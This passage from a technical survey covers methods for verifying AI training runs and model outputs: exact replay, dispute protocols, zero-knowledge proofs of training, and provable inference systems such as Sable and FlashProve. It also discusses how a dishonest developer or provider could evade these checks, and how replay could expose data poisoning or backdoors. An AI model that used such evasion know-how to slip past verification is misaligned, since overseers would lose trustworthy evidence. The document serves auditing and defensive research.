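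A dishonest prover could also choose its logged roundings to influence the result. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a minor risk, because the prover could only select among models that were trained on the agreed data and differ in a few roundings. They leave a full analysis to future work.

### Settling disputes over a single operation

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, narrow the dispute further, so that the judge hardly has to compute anything. A client gives the same training job to two or more providers and gets the correct result if at least one of them is honest. If their results differ, they go through these steps:

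1. The providers send hashes of a few checkpoints to a referee, who can be the client.
2. The referee finds the first interval in which the hashes diverge. The providers repeat only that interval, with checkpoints closer together, and continue in this way until a single training step remains.
3. The providers send hashes of the inputs and outputs of each operation within that step, and the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
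4. If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee carries out that one operation and rejects the provider whose output is wrong.

With 20 checkpoints per round, the providers repeat less than 6% of the run. The referee's calculation takes about 1% of the resources needed to run the model. But if all the providers are dishonest, the referee accepts one of their wrong results.

Verde needs no rounding log because its software library, RepOps, makes every chip add numbers in the same order. This slows the chips down. Compared with standard software, RepOps took 67% longer to train a language model with 1 billion parameters on an A100, a data-center GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. It took 126% longer to fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters. This version of RepOps worked only with 32-bit numbers and on one GPU at a time, whereas large models train on many GPUs and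 mostly with shorter number formats.

*TAO* (2025) uses a similar dispute procedure but allows small numerical differences, with tolerances measured separately for each combination of hardware and software. Results from a new chip or software version can exceed the old tolerances and cause a dispute between honest parties. The paper covers training only as a possible extension.

Both optimistic training and Verde require someone else to repeat the whole run. A company that pays for a small fine-tuning job might also pay to have it repeated, but few organizations could repeat a run for the largest models. Exact reproduction is more useful to a regulator when combined with sampling, because it lets the verifier check any single step without allowing a tolerance for numerical differences.

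### Results on larger language models

In September 2026, Gensyn, the company that developed Verde, published Open-1B, a model whose entire first stage of training others can check in this way. Donaghy and colleagues trained the 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 GPUs. They extended RepOps to many GPUs and to 8-bit arithmetic, and kept the order of the data the same for any number of GPUs. Anyone can replay a step on a single NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and compare the result bit for bit with the published hash.

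Donaghy and colleagues estimate that training this way cost about five times as much as with optimized standard software. That estimate excludes hashing the model's state, which the released run did after every step. With hashing, their measured speeds imply a factor of nearly seven, though they expect to remove most of the cost that hashing adds. The expense limited Open-1B to a tenth of the training data of a comparable open model, OLMo 2 1B, and it scores lower on most tests.

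An undeclared document would change the hash of the step in which it appeared, so full replay would expose even a backdoor planted with a few documents. But someone has to replay that step, and the run has 80,957 steps. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on a machine with eight H100s, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and more than two years to replay the whole run. The published checkpoints are also 100 steps apart, so checking a step between them means first replaying every step since the previous checkpoint. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each certify some steps and together cover the run.

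*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) greatly reduces the overhead of checking for the prover. At every training step, its software projects the weights onto a fixed set of directions to make a fingerprint, then adds it to a signed chain. The fingerprints prevent the prover from swapping the weights between steps. The software also replays about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The test covered 100 million tokens, a tiny part of a full training run.

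In tests on falsified data, the memorization method of Choi and colleagues did not reliably detect added documents. The new method almost always detected additions, removals and substitutions in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. However, these tests used falsified data spread evenly over the run, and a 1% replay would almost always miss a single altered step.

The low overhead also depends on the strong assumption that the prover can't alter or imitate the program that selects and checks the steps. Liu and Sharma obscure the program's code, but it runs on the prover's own machine. Their formal argument relies on a cryptographic proof system, which they replaced with this program for speed. The assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, the system's intended use. A regulator would have less reason to rely on it when the prover is a large AI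 company with skilled engineers and a motive to break the program.

For fine-tuning, exact replay already works on larger models. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also tried to improve on random sampling by having the verifier check more often the steps where records the prover committed to beforehand show an unusual change in the loss or the weights.

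How well this works depends on the type of cheating. In short runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, the steps that looked unusual included 9 of the 15 in which Xia and colleagues had tampered with the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the update. On a smaller model, the targeted audit took 49% or 67% less time than a random one with the same chance of finding a tampered learning rate, but 38% more time for skipped updates. Xia and colleagues calculated the number of checks using where they had cheated, which a real verifier wouldn't know. A prover could also falsify the records to make a bad step look normal, so the verifier still has to check some steps at random.

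## Can training be proved without revealing the data or the weights?

A verifier who checks a transcript by retraining needs the data and the weights, or must trust a machine that has them. A zero-knowledge proof of training would remove this requirement. The developer would publish commitments to its dataset, starting weights and final weights, together with a proof that the declared procedure produces the final weights from the starting ones.

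Such a proof would also show that training between the two sets of weights used no data outside the committed dataset, provided it covers every step and every batch comes from that dataset. Signed records and transcript tests do not establish this. The systems built so far can do it only for small models or for small adjustments to large ones.

### What the proof has to cover

Each training step has three parts, and the proof has to cover all of them:

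1. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data and the program computes the loss.
2. In the backward pass, the program works back through the layers and computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. These numbers are the gradients.
3. In the optimizer update, the program uses the gradients to adjust the weights. The simplest rule is w_new = w_old − η × g, where g is the gradient and η is the learning rate. The widely used AdamW rule also keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, and the proof has to carry these from step to step.

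A proof that a model gave a certain answer covers only one forward pass. A proof of training must also cover the backward pass, which adds two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass. The developer has to prove both passes for every training step, so the computation needed grows in proportion to the length of the run. Software can merge the proofs of many steps into one short proof, which saves the verifier time, but the developer still has to prove each step first.

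A proof about an integer copy of the model may be good enough for a single answer, but over thousands of training steps, rounding differences make the copy diverge from the real model. The developer must therefore either train in the proof system's integer arithmetic or use a proof system that reproduces the GPU's rounding exactly.

### Proofs of single steps

Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) proves complete training steps of VGG-11, an image network with about 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove each step. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 102 days. Verification takes about 0.13 seconds.

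They also list the time needed by ZKAudit, the system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) that ties proofs of training and inference to the same commitment. It took 328 seconds per step for MobileNet v2, an image network with 3.5 million parameters. These figures give only a rough idea of the computation required, because the two systems differ in model and dataset. Language models are often a hundred or a thousand times larger than the models used here.

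Fine-tuning with LoRA is easier to prove because it changes only a small set of added weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes a system that proves the forward pass one layer at a time, then the loss, the gradients and the update. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step for a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 250 seconds on an A100 GPU. At that rate, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove.

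A regulator would usually want to know about a whole run and the rules it followed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link the training steps to each other and to a data policy. Before training, the developer publishes the Merkle root of the dataset and hashes of the starting weights and of a manifest that lists the training settings and data rules. Each entry in the dataset's tree includes the example's source, licence and category. For every step, the developer proves that the batch came from this tree and that the update followed the manifest. The software then merges the step proofs into one proof for the whole run.

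The policy can limit how often training uses a certain kind of data:

Σ M·eₜ ≤ γ

Here eₜ marks the examples used in step t, M sorts them into categories, and γ contains the limit for each category. The sum runs over one epoch (one pass through the training data). In one setting, an epoch could use at most 600 medical examples. The developer can prove that it kept to the limit without revealing which examples it used. But the proof relies on the dataset's labels, so a medical text that the developer labelled as general would not count towards the medical limit.

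Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 seconds per step for a small LoRA adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice as large, on a server with two to four GPUs. At the lower figure, 10,000 steps would take nearly two days. A laptop checked the final proof in about 0.2 seconds. When they changed the learning rate during a run, the proof failed, as it should. The whole-number arithmetic raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, by 2–3%. These times can't be compared with VeriLoRA's much longer ones, because the description of the experiments doesn't give the size of the model. I would want an independent replication before relying on the shorter times.

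### Proving a test result instead of the training

Since the cost comes from proving every step, one way to reduce it is to leave out the training and prove something about the finished model. Liang and colleagues do this in a protocol with six steps:

1. The verifier decides what to measure, such as the model's loss on a text, and which range of results it will accept. The developer's software turns this measurement and the model's architecture, which is public in this scheme, into equations.
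2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The verifier chooses the test text and sends it to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the text, reports the score, and commits to the intermediate results of each layer.
5. Starting from the last layer, the developer proves that each layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights. The input of one layer is the output of the layer before it, so these proofs form a chain that leads back to the test text.
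6. The verifier accepts if every check succeeds and the score is in the agreed range.

Because the developer commits to the weights before it sees the text, it can't adjust them to do well on that text.

Most of the work in step 5 consists of checking very long sums, since every number in a matrix product is a sum. The protocol uses a method called sumcheck, which lets the verifier check a sum without adding up its terms. Suppose the developer claims that four committed numbers, 3, 1, 4 and 2, add up to 10. It arranges them in a square, so that the formula T(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y gives the four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1. The check then proceeds as follows:

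1. The developer adds up the two values of y and sends the result, g(x) = 4 + 2x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 6 = 10.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, and computes g(5) = 14.
3. The developer sends the formula for that x, which is h(y) = 8 − 2y. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 8 + 6 = 14.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, and computes h(7) = −6. The developer uses its commitment to prove that T(5, 7) is indeed −6.

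If the developer had claimed a sum of 11, it would have had to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random x would almost certainly expose the difference. The real protocol picks x from about 2²⁵⁵ numbers and hides the formulas behind random masks. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of eight million terms takes 23 rounds.

Liang and colleagues report proving times, for a text of 512 tokens on one A100, of 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second. These figures are sums of separate timings for the main operations, run on artificial data, and the figure for the largest model is partly interpolated. The figures also exclude the commitment to the weights, which the developer has to make only once and which took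 another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. A serious test would need many texts, and proving 1,000 of them one at a time would take about 36 hours for the largest model.

The proof certifies an outcome and contains no information about the training, so the work needed to produce it doesn't depend on how long the developer trained the model. A developer that had used pirated books, exceeded a compute limit or stolen the weights from a competitor could produce an equally valid proof.

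The verifier can still look for traces of the training data, for example by choosing a newspaper article as the test text and checking for an unusually low loss. A normal loss doesn't prove that the article was left out of training, since models don't memorize everything they train on. Users would need a separate proof that their answers come from the committed weights.

### Proving random parts of the run

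Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system in which the developer still makes a claim about the training run but proves only the parts that a verifier selects at random. The system is designed for pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, and nobody has yet built it in full.

Before training, the developer writes a specification of every operation in a training step, including the order in which the GPUs add numbers. It publishes a single hash that covers the specification, the dataset and the starting weights:

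h = H(H(specification) ∥ Merkle root of dataset ∥ Merkle root of starting weights)

The sign ∥ means that the developer joins the values before hashing them. The specification stays secret, so the verifier doesn't learn the model's architecture. To check that the developer's machines can carry out the specification, the verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer trains on them for one step and proves that step.

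During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes. Network taps, devices on the cables between machines, separately hash the data that passes through. Without the taps, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. It is safer for the verifier to own the taps, but network cards in the developer's machines can sign the hashes instead. This is easier to install but requires trust in the cards.

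The verifier also commits to a secret random number before training starts and reveals it only after the developer's hashes are final. The number determines which parts the developer must prove, so the developer can't know in advance which parts those will be. Because the verifier has already committed to the number, it can't change the selection later.

### One challenge from start to finish

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues explain the procedure with a network of two layers on two machines. The first machine multiplies its input by its weights, replaces negative results with zero, and sends the results to the second machine. Suppose the verifier selects one number from the first machine's output at a certain step:

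1. The developer loads the weights it saved for that step and repeats the computation. Say that the relevant row of the input is (2, −1, 3) and the relevant column of the weights is (4, 5, 1).
2. The proof software uses Merkle paths to check that the row and the column match the published hashes.
3. It computes 2 × 4 + (−1) × 5 + 3 × 1 = 6, using the GPU's own order of addition and rounding, and checks that the committed output also contains 6 in that place.
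4. It replaces the number with zero if it is negative. Here 6 stays 6, and the software checks this against the next published hash.
5. It checks that 6 appears in the right place in the message that the network tap hashed.
6. It produces a proof that all these checks succeeded. The verifier receives the proof but none of the numbers.

If the developer had trained with weights other than those it declared, the message on the cable would normally contain a different number, and step 5 would fail.

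A real model has matrices with millions of entries, and checking all of them would take far too long. For exact arithmetic, Freivalds' algorithm offers a shortcut. To check whether A × B = C, the verifier picks a random vector r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes much less computation than multiplying the matrices. But on a GPU the two sides involve different rounding, so they can differ even when the developer is honest. The design therefore checks 4,605 random entries of each matrix product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

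The developer must also keep the weights from each step until the verifier has chosen which steps to check. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the weights from 100 steps take up 81 terabytes. If the verifier wants to choose from the whole run, the developer must keep far more, or recreate old steps from checkpoints.

### The estimated cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with a training budget of $100 million:

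| Part of the design | Share of the training budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the GPUs give identical results every time | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for optimized software; an unoptimized version adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing the weights from 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proving the selected parts | About 0.33% | Estimate |
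| Total | About 2–10% | Mostly estimated |

They expect that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips.

The 0.33% covers 10,000 proofs of single operations, 600 proofs of one or several layers, and only ten proofs of complete steps. These may be too few to catch a developer that cheats in a small part of the run. The security analysis assumes that the verifier samples 1,000 steps, which would almost certainly include a false one if 1% of all steps were false. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that 500 to 1,000 random challenges would cost $7–14 million, which the 2–10% does not include. Even with 1,000 samples, the verifier would have about a 1% chance of selecting a false step if only one in 100,000 were false.

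Checking how much compute a developer used would be much cheaper, at an estimated $15,000–25,000. Each step proof can include a running total of the operations so far and show that it is below a declared limit. A developer that wanted to exceed the limit unnoticed would have to use a larger model, more data or more steps than it declared. A larger model wouldn't fit the committed specification, and the network taps would register the extra steps. If the developer used α times as much data as it declared, then Q random checks of the input would expose it with probability

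P = 1 − α^(−Q)

Seven checks would therefore detect a doubling of the data with a probability of about 99%.

### Does this refute the earlier estimates?

Earlier analysts considered zero-knowledge proofs impractical for large training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who estimated that such proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive and said that the developer would have to reveal the model's architecture. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their own design as roughly 100,000 times cheaper.

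The two figures measure different things. If a run of 100,000 steps costs $100 million, each step costs $1,000. In the new design, proving one complete step costs about $14,000, so proving every step would cost about 14 times as much as the training, even if only a sample of entries were checked in each matrix. Checking every entry would multiply that by roughly 100,000, to more than a million times the cost of training. On its own assumptions, the design makes a complete proof no cheaper than Baker and colleagues thought, and nearly all of the saving comes from proving only a small random sample.

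For many purposes, it is enough to prove a sample of the training run. Unlike retraining the sample, this keeps the weights and data hidden from the verifier. But it can't show, as a complete proof would, that no undeclared document went into the model.

The design also leaves out much of current practice. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which send each token to a few of many specialized sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks depends on the data, so the developer can't write it into the specification in advance. The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the proof would also have to include the model's own attempts at each task, or training across several data centers, where different parties may control the connections. The taps also miss traffic between GPUs inside the same machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe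 all of these can be added without starting again.

The most important test is a proof of the backward pass in the GPU's own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has produced one for a complete language model, and they propose a model with at least a million parameters as a first target. If such a proof is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. They also need to show that GPUs can give identical results at full scale. When developers split each layer across the GPUs in a machine, the current repeatable settings reduce communication speed between the GPUs by 64–89%, though a custom program might avoid most of that loss.

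Hardware errors complicate verification further. A training run of this size would probably contain between 100 and 1,000 random errors that the hardware doesn't report. Any one of them could make an honest developer fail a check, and a dishonest developer could try to pass off its changes as such errors.

A working prototype would also show how fast the proofs run. The estimates assume that a GPU can process about a million of the proof's equations per second, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge may be optimistic. If proving were ten times slower, proving ten complete steps would still cost only $1.4 million, but proving 1,000 would cost $140 million, more than the training itself.

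## Can a provider prove which model wrote an answer?

A company that serves a model to the public could attach a proof to each answer, showing that the answer came from the weights the company had committed to. This takes much less computation than proving a training run. FlashProve, a system that Anthropic and its partners released in November 2026, can produce such proofs for a model with about 400 billion parameters. But it proves the output of an integer copy of the model, which often produces different words from the version that providers normally serve.

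### The claim

The simplest form of the claim is y = F(W, x), where W is the committed weights, x the prompt, y the reply and F the model's computation. This formula omits details that a dishonest provider could exploit. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore describes a system whose claim also fixes the rules for choosing tokens and ending a reply, along with a random number that the user supplies.

The user sends a number because most services pick each token partly at random, and a provider that controlled the randomness could try different seeds until the model wrote a reply the provider liked. Sable hashes the user's number together with the prompt, the commitment and the rules, and the hash determines every random choice. A provider could still refuse to answer until the user sent a convenient number, so Solberg suggests that users count refusals.

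Without a rule for ending a reply, the first half of a valid reply would also be valid, and a provider could save money by cutting answers short. The prompt also has to be complete. Providers often put their own instructions before the user's text, and Sable requires that the user see them. If they were hidden, the proof would not show that the model gave this reply to the prompt the user sees.

The model writes its reply one token at a time, but once the reply exists, the prover can run the prompt and reply through the model in a single pass. This pass gives the model's scores for the next token at every position. The proof covers the pass and the choice of token at each position.

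### Checking a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of matrix products, each of which multiplies numbers computed from the text by some of the model's weights. The prover commits to the weights once, and every later proof refers to that commitment.

Sumcheck, the method for checking long sums, can also check a whole matrix product at once. Suppose A holds the numbers computed from the text, with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B holds the weights, with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The check goes like this:

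1. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2. A random number r means "take 1 − r times the first item plus r times the second". With r = 3, the rows of C combine into −2 × (19, 22) + 3 × (43, 50) = (91, 106). With r = 2, these two numbers combine into −91 + 2 × 106 = 121.
2. If C is correct, A and B must lead to the same number. Combining the rows of A with r = 3 gives (7, 8), and combining the columns of B with r = 2 gives (7, 9). The sum 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 is indeed 121.
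3. The prover now has to prove only this sum. It writes the two terms as one formula, g(k) = (7 + k)(7 + 2k) = 49 + 21k + 2k², which gives 49 for k = 0 and 72 for k = 1. The verifier checks that these add up to 121.
4. The verifier picks a random k, say 4, and computes g(4) = 165.
5. The prover uses its commitments to prove that A gives 7 + 4 = 11 at this point and B gives 7 + 8 = 15. The verifier checks that 11 × 15 = 165.

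If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50 for the last entry of C, step 1 would have given 127, and the prover would have needed a false formula in step 3. Sable's verifier picks k from about 2¹²⁴ numbers, so the false formula would almost certainly fail in the last step.

In a real proof the verifier doesn't see C. It gets the number 121 from the check of the next operation in the model, and the value of A in step 5 becomes the claim to check for the previous operation. The checks therefore run backwards from the reply to the prompt.

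The method adds little work for large matrices. Multiplying two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices in the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications, which the provider needs anyway to compute the answer. The provider's extra work for the sumcheck grows only with the number of entries in A and B, which is 50 million here.

### Checking the other steps with tables

Between the matrix products, the model rounds numbers and applies functions that sums and products can't express. One such function, SiLU, leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The designers of a proof system compute a table of every permitted input and its rounded output in advance. The prover then must show that every input-output pair it used is in the table.

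Sable does this with a method called LogUp. Suppose the table for SiLU has only four rows, −1 → 0, 0 → 0, 1 → 1 and 2 → 2, and the model used the pairs 2 → 2, 1 → 1 and 2 → 2:

1. The prover commits to the pairs it used and to how often it used each row of the table, here 0, 0, 1 and 2 times.
2. The verifier picks a random multiplier, say 10, and turns each pair into one number, the input plus 10 times the output. The table becomes −1, 0, 11, 22, and the used pairs become 22, 11, 22.
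3. The verifier picks another random number Z, say 12. The fractions 1/(Z − number) for the used pairs must add up to the same total as those for the table, with each table row counted as often as the prover said.

The used pairs give 1/(12 − 22) + 1/(12 − 11) + 1/(12 − 22) = 0.8. The table gives 1 × 1/(12 − 11) + 2 × 1/(12 − 22), which is also 0.8. If the prover had used the false pair 1 → 2, 21 would have appeared among the used pairs but not in the table. To make the totals match, the prover would have had to guess Z before committing to the counts. With millions of pairs, the verifier has the prover prove the total with more sumchecks instead of adding up the fractions itself.

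Lookups also confirm that the prover rounded correctly. If the model divides 1,003 by 16 and rounds the result, the answer c must satisfy 0 ≤ 1,003 + 8 − 16c < 16. The middle expression is 19 for c = 62, 3 for c = 63 and −13 for c = 64, so only 63 passes. Ordinary GPU arithmetic has no single correct answer like this, so the designers first convert the model to whole numbers.

A proof system's arithmetic starts again from zero at some large number p, as a clock does at twelve. In Sable, p is 2,130,706,433, so each number fits into 32 bits and the computation is fast. But a false equation whose two sides differ by exactly p would pass the check, so Solberg proves for each type of operation that the numbers stay too small to differ by that much. The table check has a similar weakness, because p copies of the same false pair would cancel out. A text of 16,384 tokens takes about 700 billion lookups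 on a model with 32 billion parameters, far more than p, so the prover splits them into groups of at most about a billion.

### How much the cost has fallen

In 2024, zkLLM was one of the fastest systems for proving what a language model computed. It needed roughly 15 minutes to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters, according to *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024). In 2025, Qu, Sun and colleagues presented *zkGPT*, which proves GPT-2's computation in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor, though GPT-2 has only about a hundredth as many parameters. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still reported that zero-knowledge verification took thousands of times as long as ordinary inference, citing zkLLM.

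On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a system it developed with researchers from the universities EPFL and MIT and the cryptographic proof company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two reasons why users need proofs of inference: a routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might tamper with the reply on its way to the user. It adds that these proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

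The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with public weights. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it processes each token with only about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters, and the prover has to prove only the computation that involves them. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU and 24 processor cores.

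| System | Model | Length of text | Proving time per token | Per token and billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 0.44 s | 34 ms |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion active | 1,000 tokens | 51 s | 3,200 ms |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 0.023 s | 0.7 ms |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion active | 1,024 tokens | 0.009 s | 0.6 ms |

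The last two columns are calculated from the total times that the developers or others reported. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) gives VerInf's time as 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, citing Anthropic's technical report. The systems ran on different hardware and don't prove exactly the same thing, so small differences in the table mean little. But even allowing for faster chips, both systems from November 2026 need far less computation than zkLLM did. Infobae also mentions a company, Attestable, which reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model but hasn't published its code.

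Proving an answer still takes much more computation than producing it. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a common program for serving models, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. The comparison is with vLLM reading prompts, which is usually much faster per token than writing replies, so the factor would probably be lower for long replies.

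FlashProve also reaches its speed by proving 24 requests together. At 110 tokens per second, a batch of 24 requests with 1,024 tokens each takes nearly four minutes, so a user would see the answer long before the proof. That delay is too long for a chat but would matter little in an audit. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

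The user's side of the check takes relatively little computing. A user downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once and a proof of about 19 MB for each request. Checking the proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and doesn't need a GPU.

### The integer copy gives different answers

By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the one with the highest score after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token of a reply did not measurably change the speed. This makes sense because one pass through the model already gives the scores at every position.

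Getting an ordinary reply to pass such a check is much harder. The developers compared 192 replies that the model had written using normal floating-point arithmetic with the integer copy's choices, and none matched the copy's top choice at every token. They only scored these replies and did not produce and check full proofs.

Differences at individual tokens help explain this result. Solberg reports that on two sets of Wikipedia text, the copy's top choice differed from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If differences occurred independently at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match throughout with a probability of 0.932¹⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. A model's top choice usually has a higher probability in its own replies than in text it didn't write, so the true match rate may be higher, but long replies would still rarely match.

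So an honest provider that serves the ordinary version would fail the strict check nearly every time, and an auditor couldn't distinguish it from one that had swapped the model. FlashProve therefore has a second setting for whole replies, which also accepts some tokens that are not the copy's top choice. This lets honest replies pass but weakens the evidence, because a provider that secretly ran a more heavily compressed version of the same model would probably also pick high-scoring tokens most of the time. The developers would have to test which of these substitutes the looser rule catches.

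Alternatively, the provider could serve the integer copy. Solberg built a serving program for Sable's copies that generates text as fast as an 8-bit floating-point version when handling one request at a time, and 79% as fast when handling 32. The Qwen2.5-32B copy's top choice of word matched the 16-bit model's at only 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. But copies of two newer models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, so disagreement about single words doesn't have to make a model much less useful. Solberg traces about a third of the Qwen2.5 copy's increase in perplexity to one place where it stores numbers in only 8 bits, so better number formats might reduce the loss.

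Serving the integer copy is the more convincing solution for safety testing. If the auditor tests the same copy that the provider serves, both can refer to the same commitment, and the copy doesn't have to closely resemble the original. However, the provider has to accept slightly worse answers and adopt new serving software. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, claims to avoid the integer copy by checking the ordinary computation within limits on its rounding errors.

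FlashProve also can't check whether a provider's random choice of tokens was fair, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short as complete. Sable checks both the sampling and whether the reply is complete.

### What the machine-checked theorems cover

The guarantee that a false claim will fail depends on a long mathematical argument, in which people easily make mistakes. FlashProve therefore presents the argument in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically. The checked argument establishes that the protocol accepts honest proofs, rejects false claims except with negligible probability, and keeps the weights secret.

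These theorems are about the protocol as the developers described it in Lean. Help Net Security reports that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the Lean description and the running code) and that the developers don't promise that all three agree. Lean also can't check that a theorem states what the developers meant, so someone has to compare each statement with the intended claim.

Two programs can check proofs. The slow one is written in Lean, and the theorems guarantee that it accepts only claims covered by the soundness result. The fast one, written in C++ for daily use, agreed with it on every test proof but has no such guarantee, so a bug could make it accept a false proof. In an important dispute, an auditor could check the proof with the Lean program instead.

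The program that produces the proofs has no formal guarantee either, but this is mostly a problem for the provider. A correct verifier rejects false claims even if the prover's software is faulty. But a fault could reveal information about the weights, which the provider wants to protect. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that even the time it takes to generate a proof might leak such information, and this version doesn't protect against that. The model's architecture is not secret in any case.

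### Why a commitment runs out

Every proof reveals a small amount of data derived from the weights. Before committing to the weights, the prover encodes them as a list twice as long. The encoding spreads any error over much of the list, so the verifier can detect it by checking a few random entries. Each new proof therefore reveals a few more entries, and anyone who knew half the list could calculate all the weights.

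Sable has no protection against this. It arranges the entries for about 8.4 million weights in 2²² groups of four, and each proof reveals 153 groups. Someone who has collected T proofs can expect to know this fraction of the groups:

1 − e^(−153T / 2²²)

The fraction reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs, after which the collector can calculate every weight. A company that used Sable for a secret model would in effect publish that model, so Solberg recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public.

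A hiding commitment mixes random numbers into the list. For example, a weight of 5 and a random number 3 could produce entries of the form 5 + 3t, which gives 8 for t = 1 and 11 for t = 2. Someone who sees only the 8 learns nothing about the weight, since any weight would fit with a suitable random number, but someone who sees both entries can calculate the 5. Adding more random numbers makes it safe to reveal more entries, but any fixed amount protects only a limited number.

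FlashProve uses a hiding commitment that serves at most 688,127 batches of 24 requests, or about 16.5 million requests. The provider then has to make a new commitment, which takes about 39 minutes. One GPU running continuously would take nearly five years to use up a commitment, but a service that proved ten million requests a day would need a new one every two days.

The 39 minutes hardly matter to a service of that size. The fresh random numbers matter more to the verifier, because they make the new commitment look unrelated to the old one even when the weights are the same. The provider would have to prove that both commitments contain the same weights, since it could otherwise change the model when it makes the new one. Song claims to have a commitment that doesn't run out, which would remove this problem.

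### How the other systems compare

Sable proves much longer texts than FlashProve and more about each reply, but its proofs are larger and don't hide the weights.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, 16 billion active per token | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| GPU | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| GPU time for the proof | 72–94 times that of vLLM reading prompts | 41–50 times that of Sable's own serving program |
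| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106–477 MiB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 s on 24 threads, 21 s on one | 19–56 s on one core |
| Are the weights hidden? | Yes | No |
| Does it check random sampling? | No | Yes |

The two figures for GPU time have different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is more efficient. Sable is clearly less efficient than FlashProve for mixture-of-experts models. Solberg calculates that FlashProve takes 6 to 11 times less time per token and active parameter than Sable does on Qwen3-30B-A3B. FlashProve works only for these models, while Sable also handles dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

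Solberg wants to shrink Sable's proofs by recursion. The prover would run the verifier's checks itself and supply a short proof that they had all succeeded. This outer proof could also hide the weights. Most of this recursive layer hasn't been built yet.

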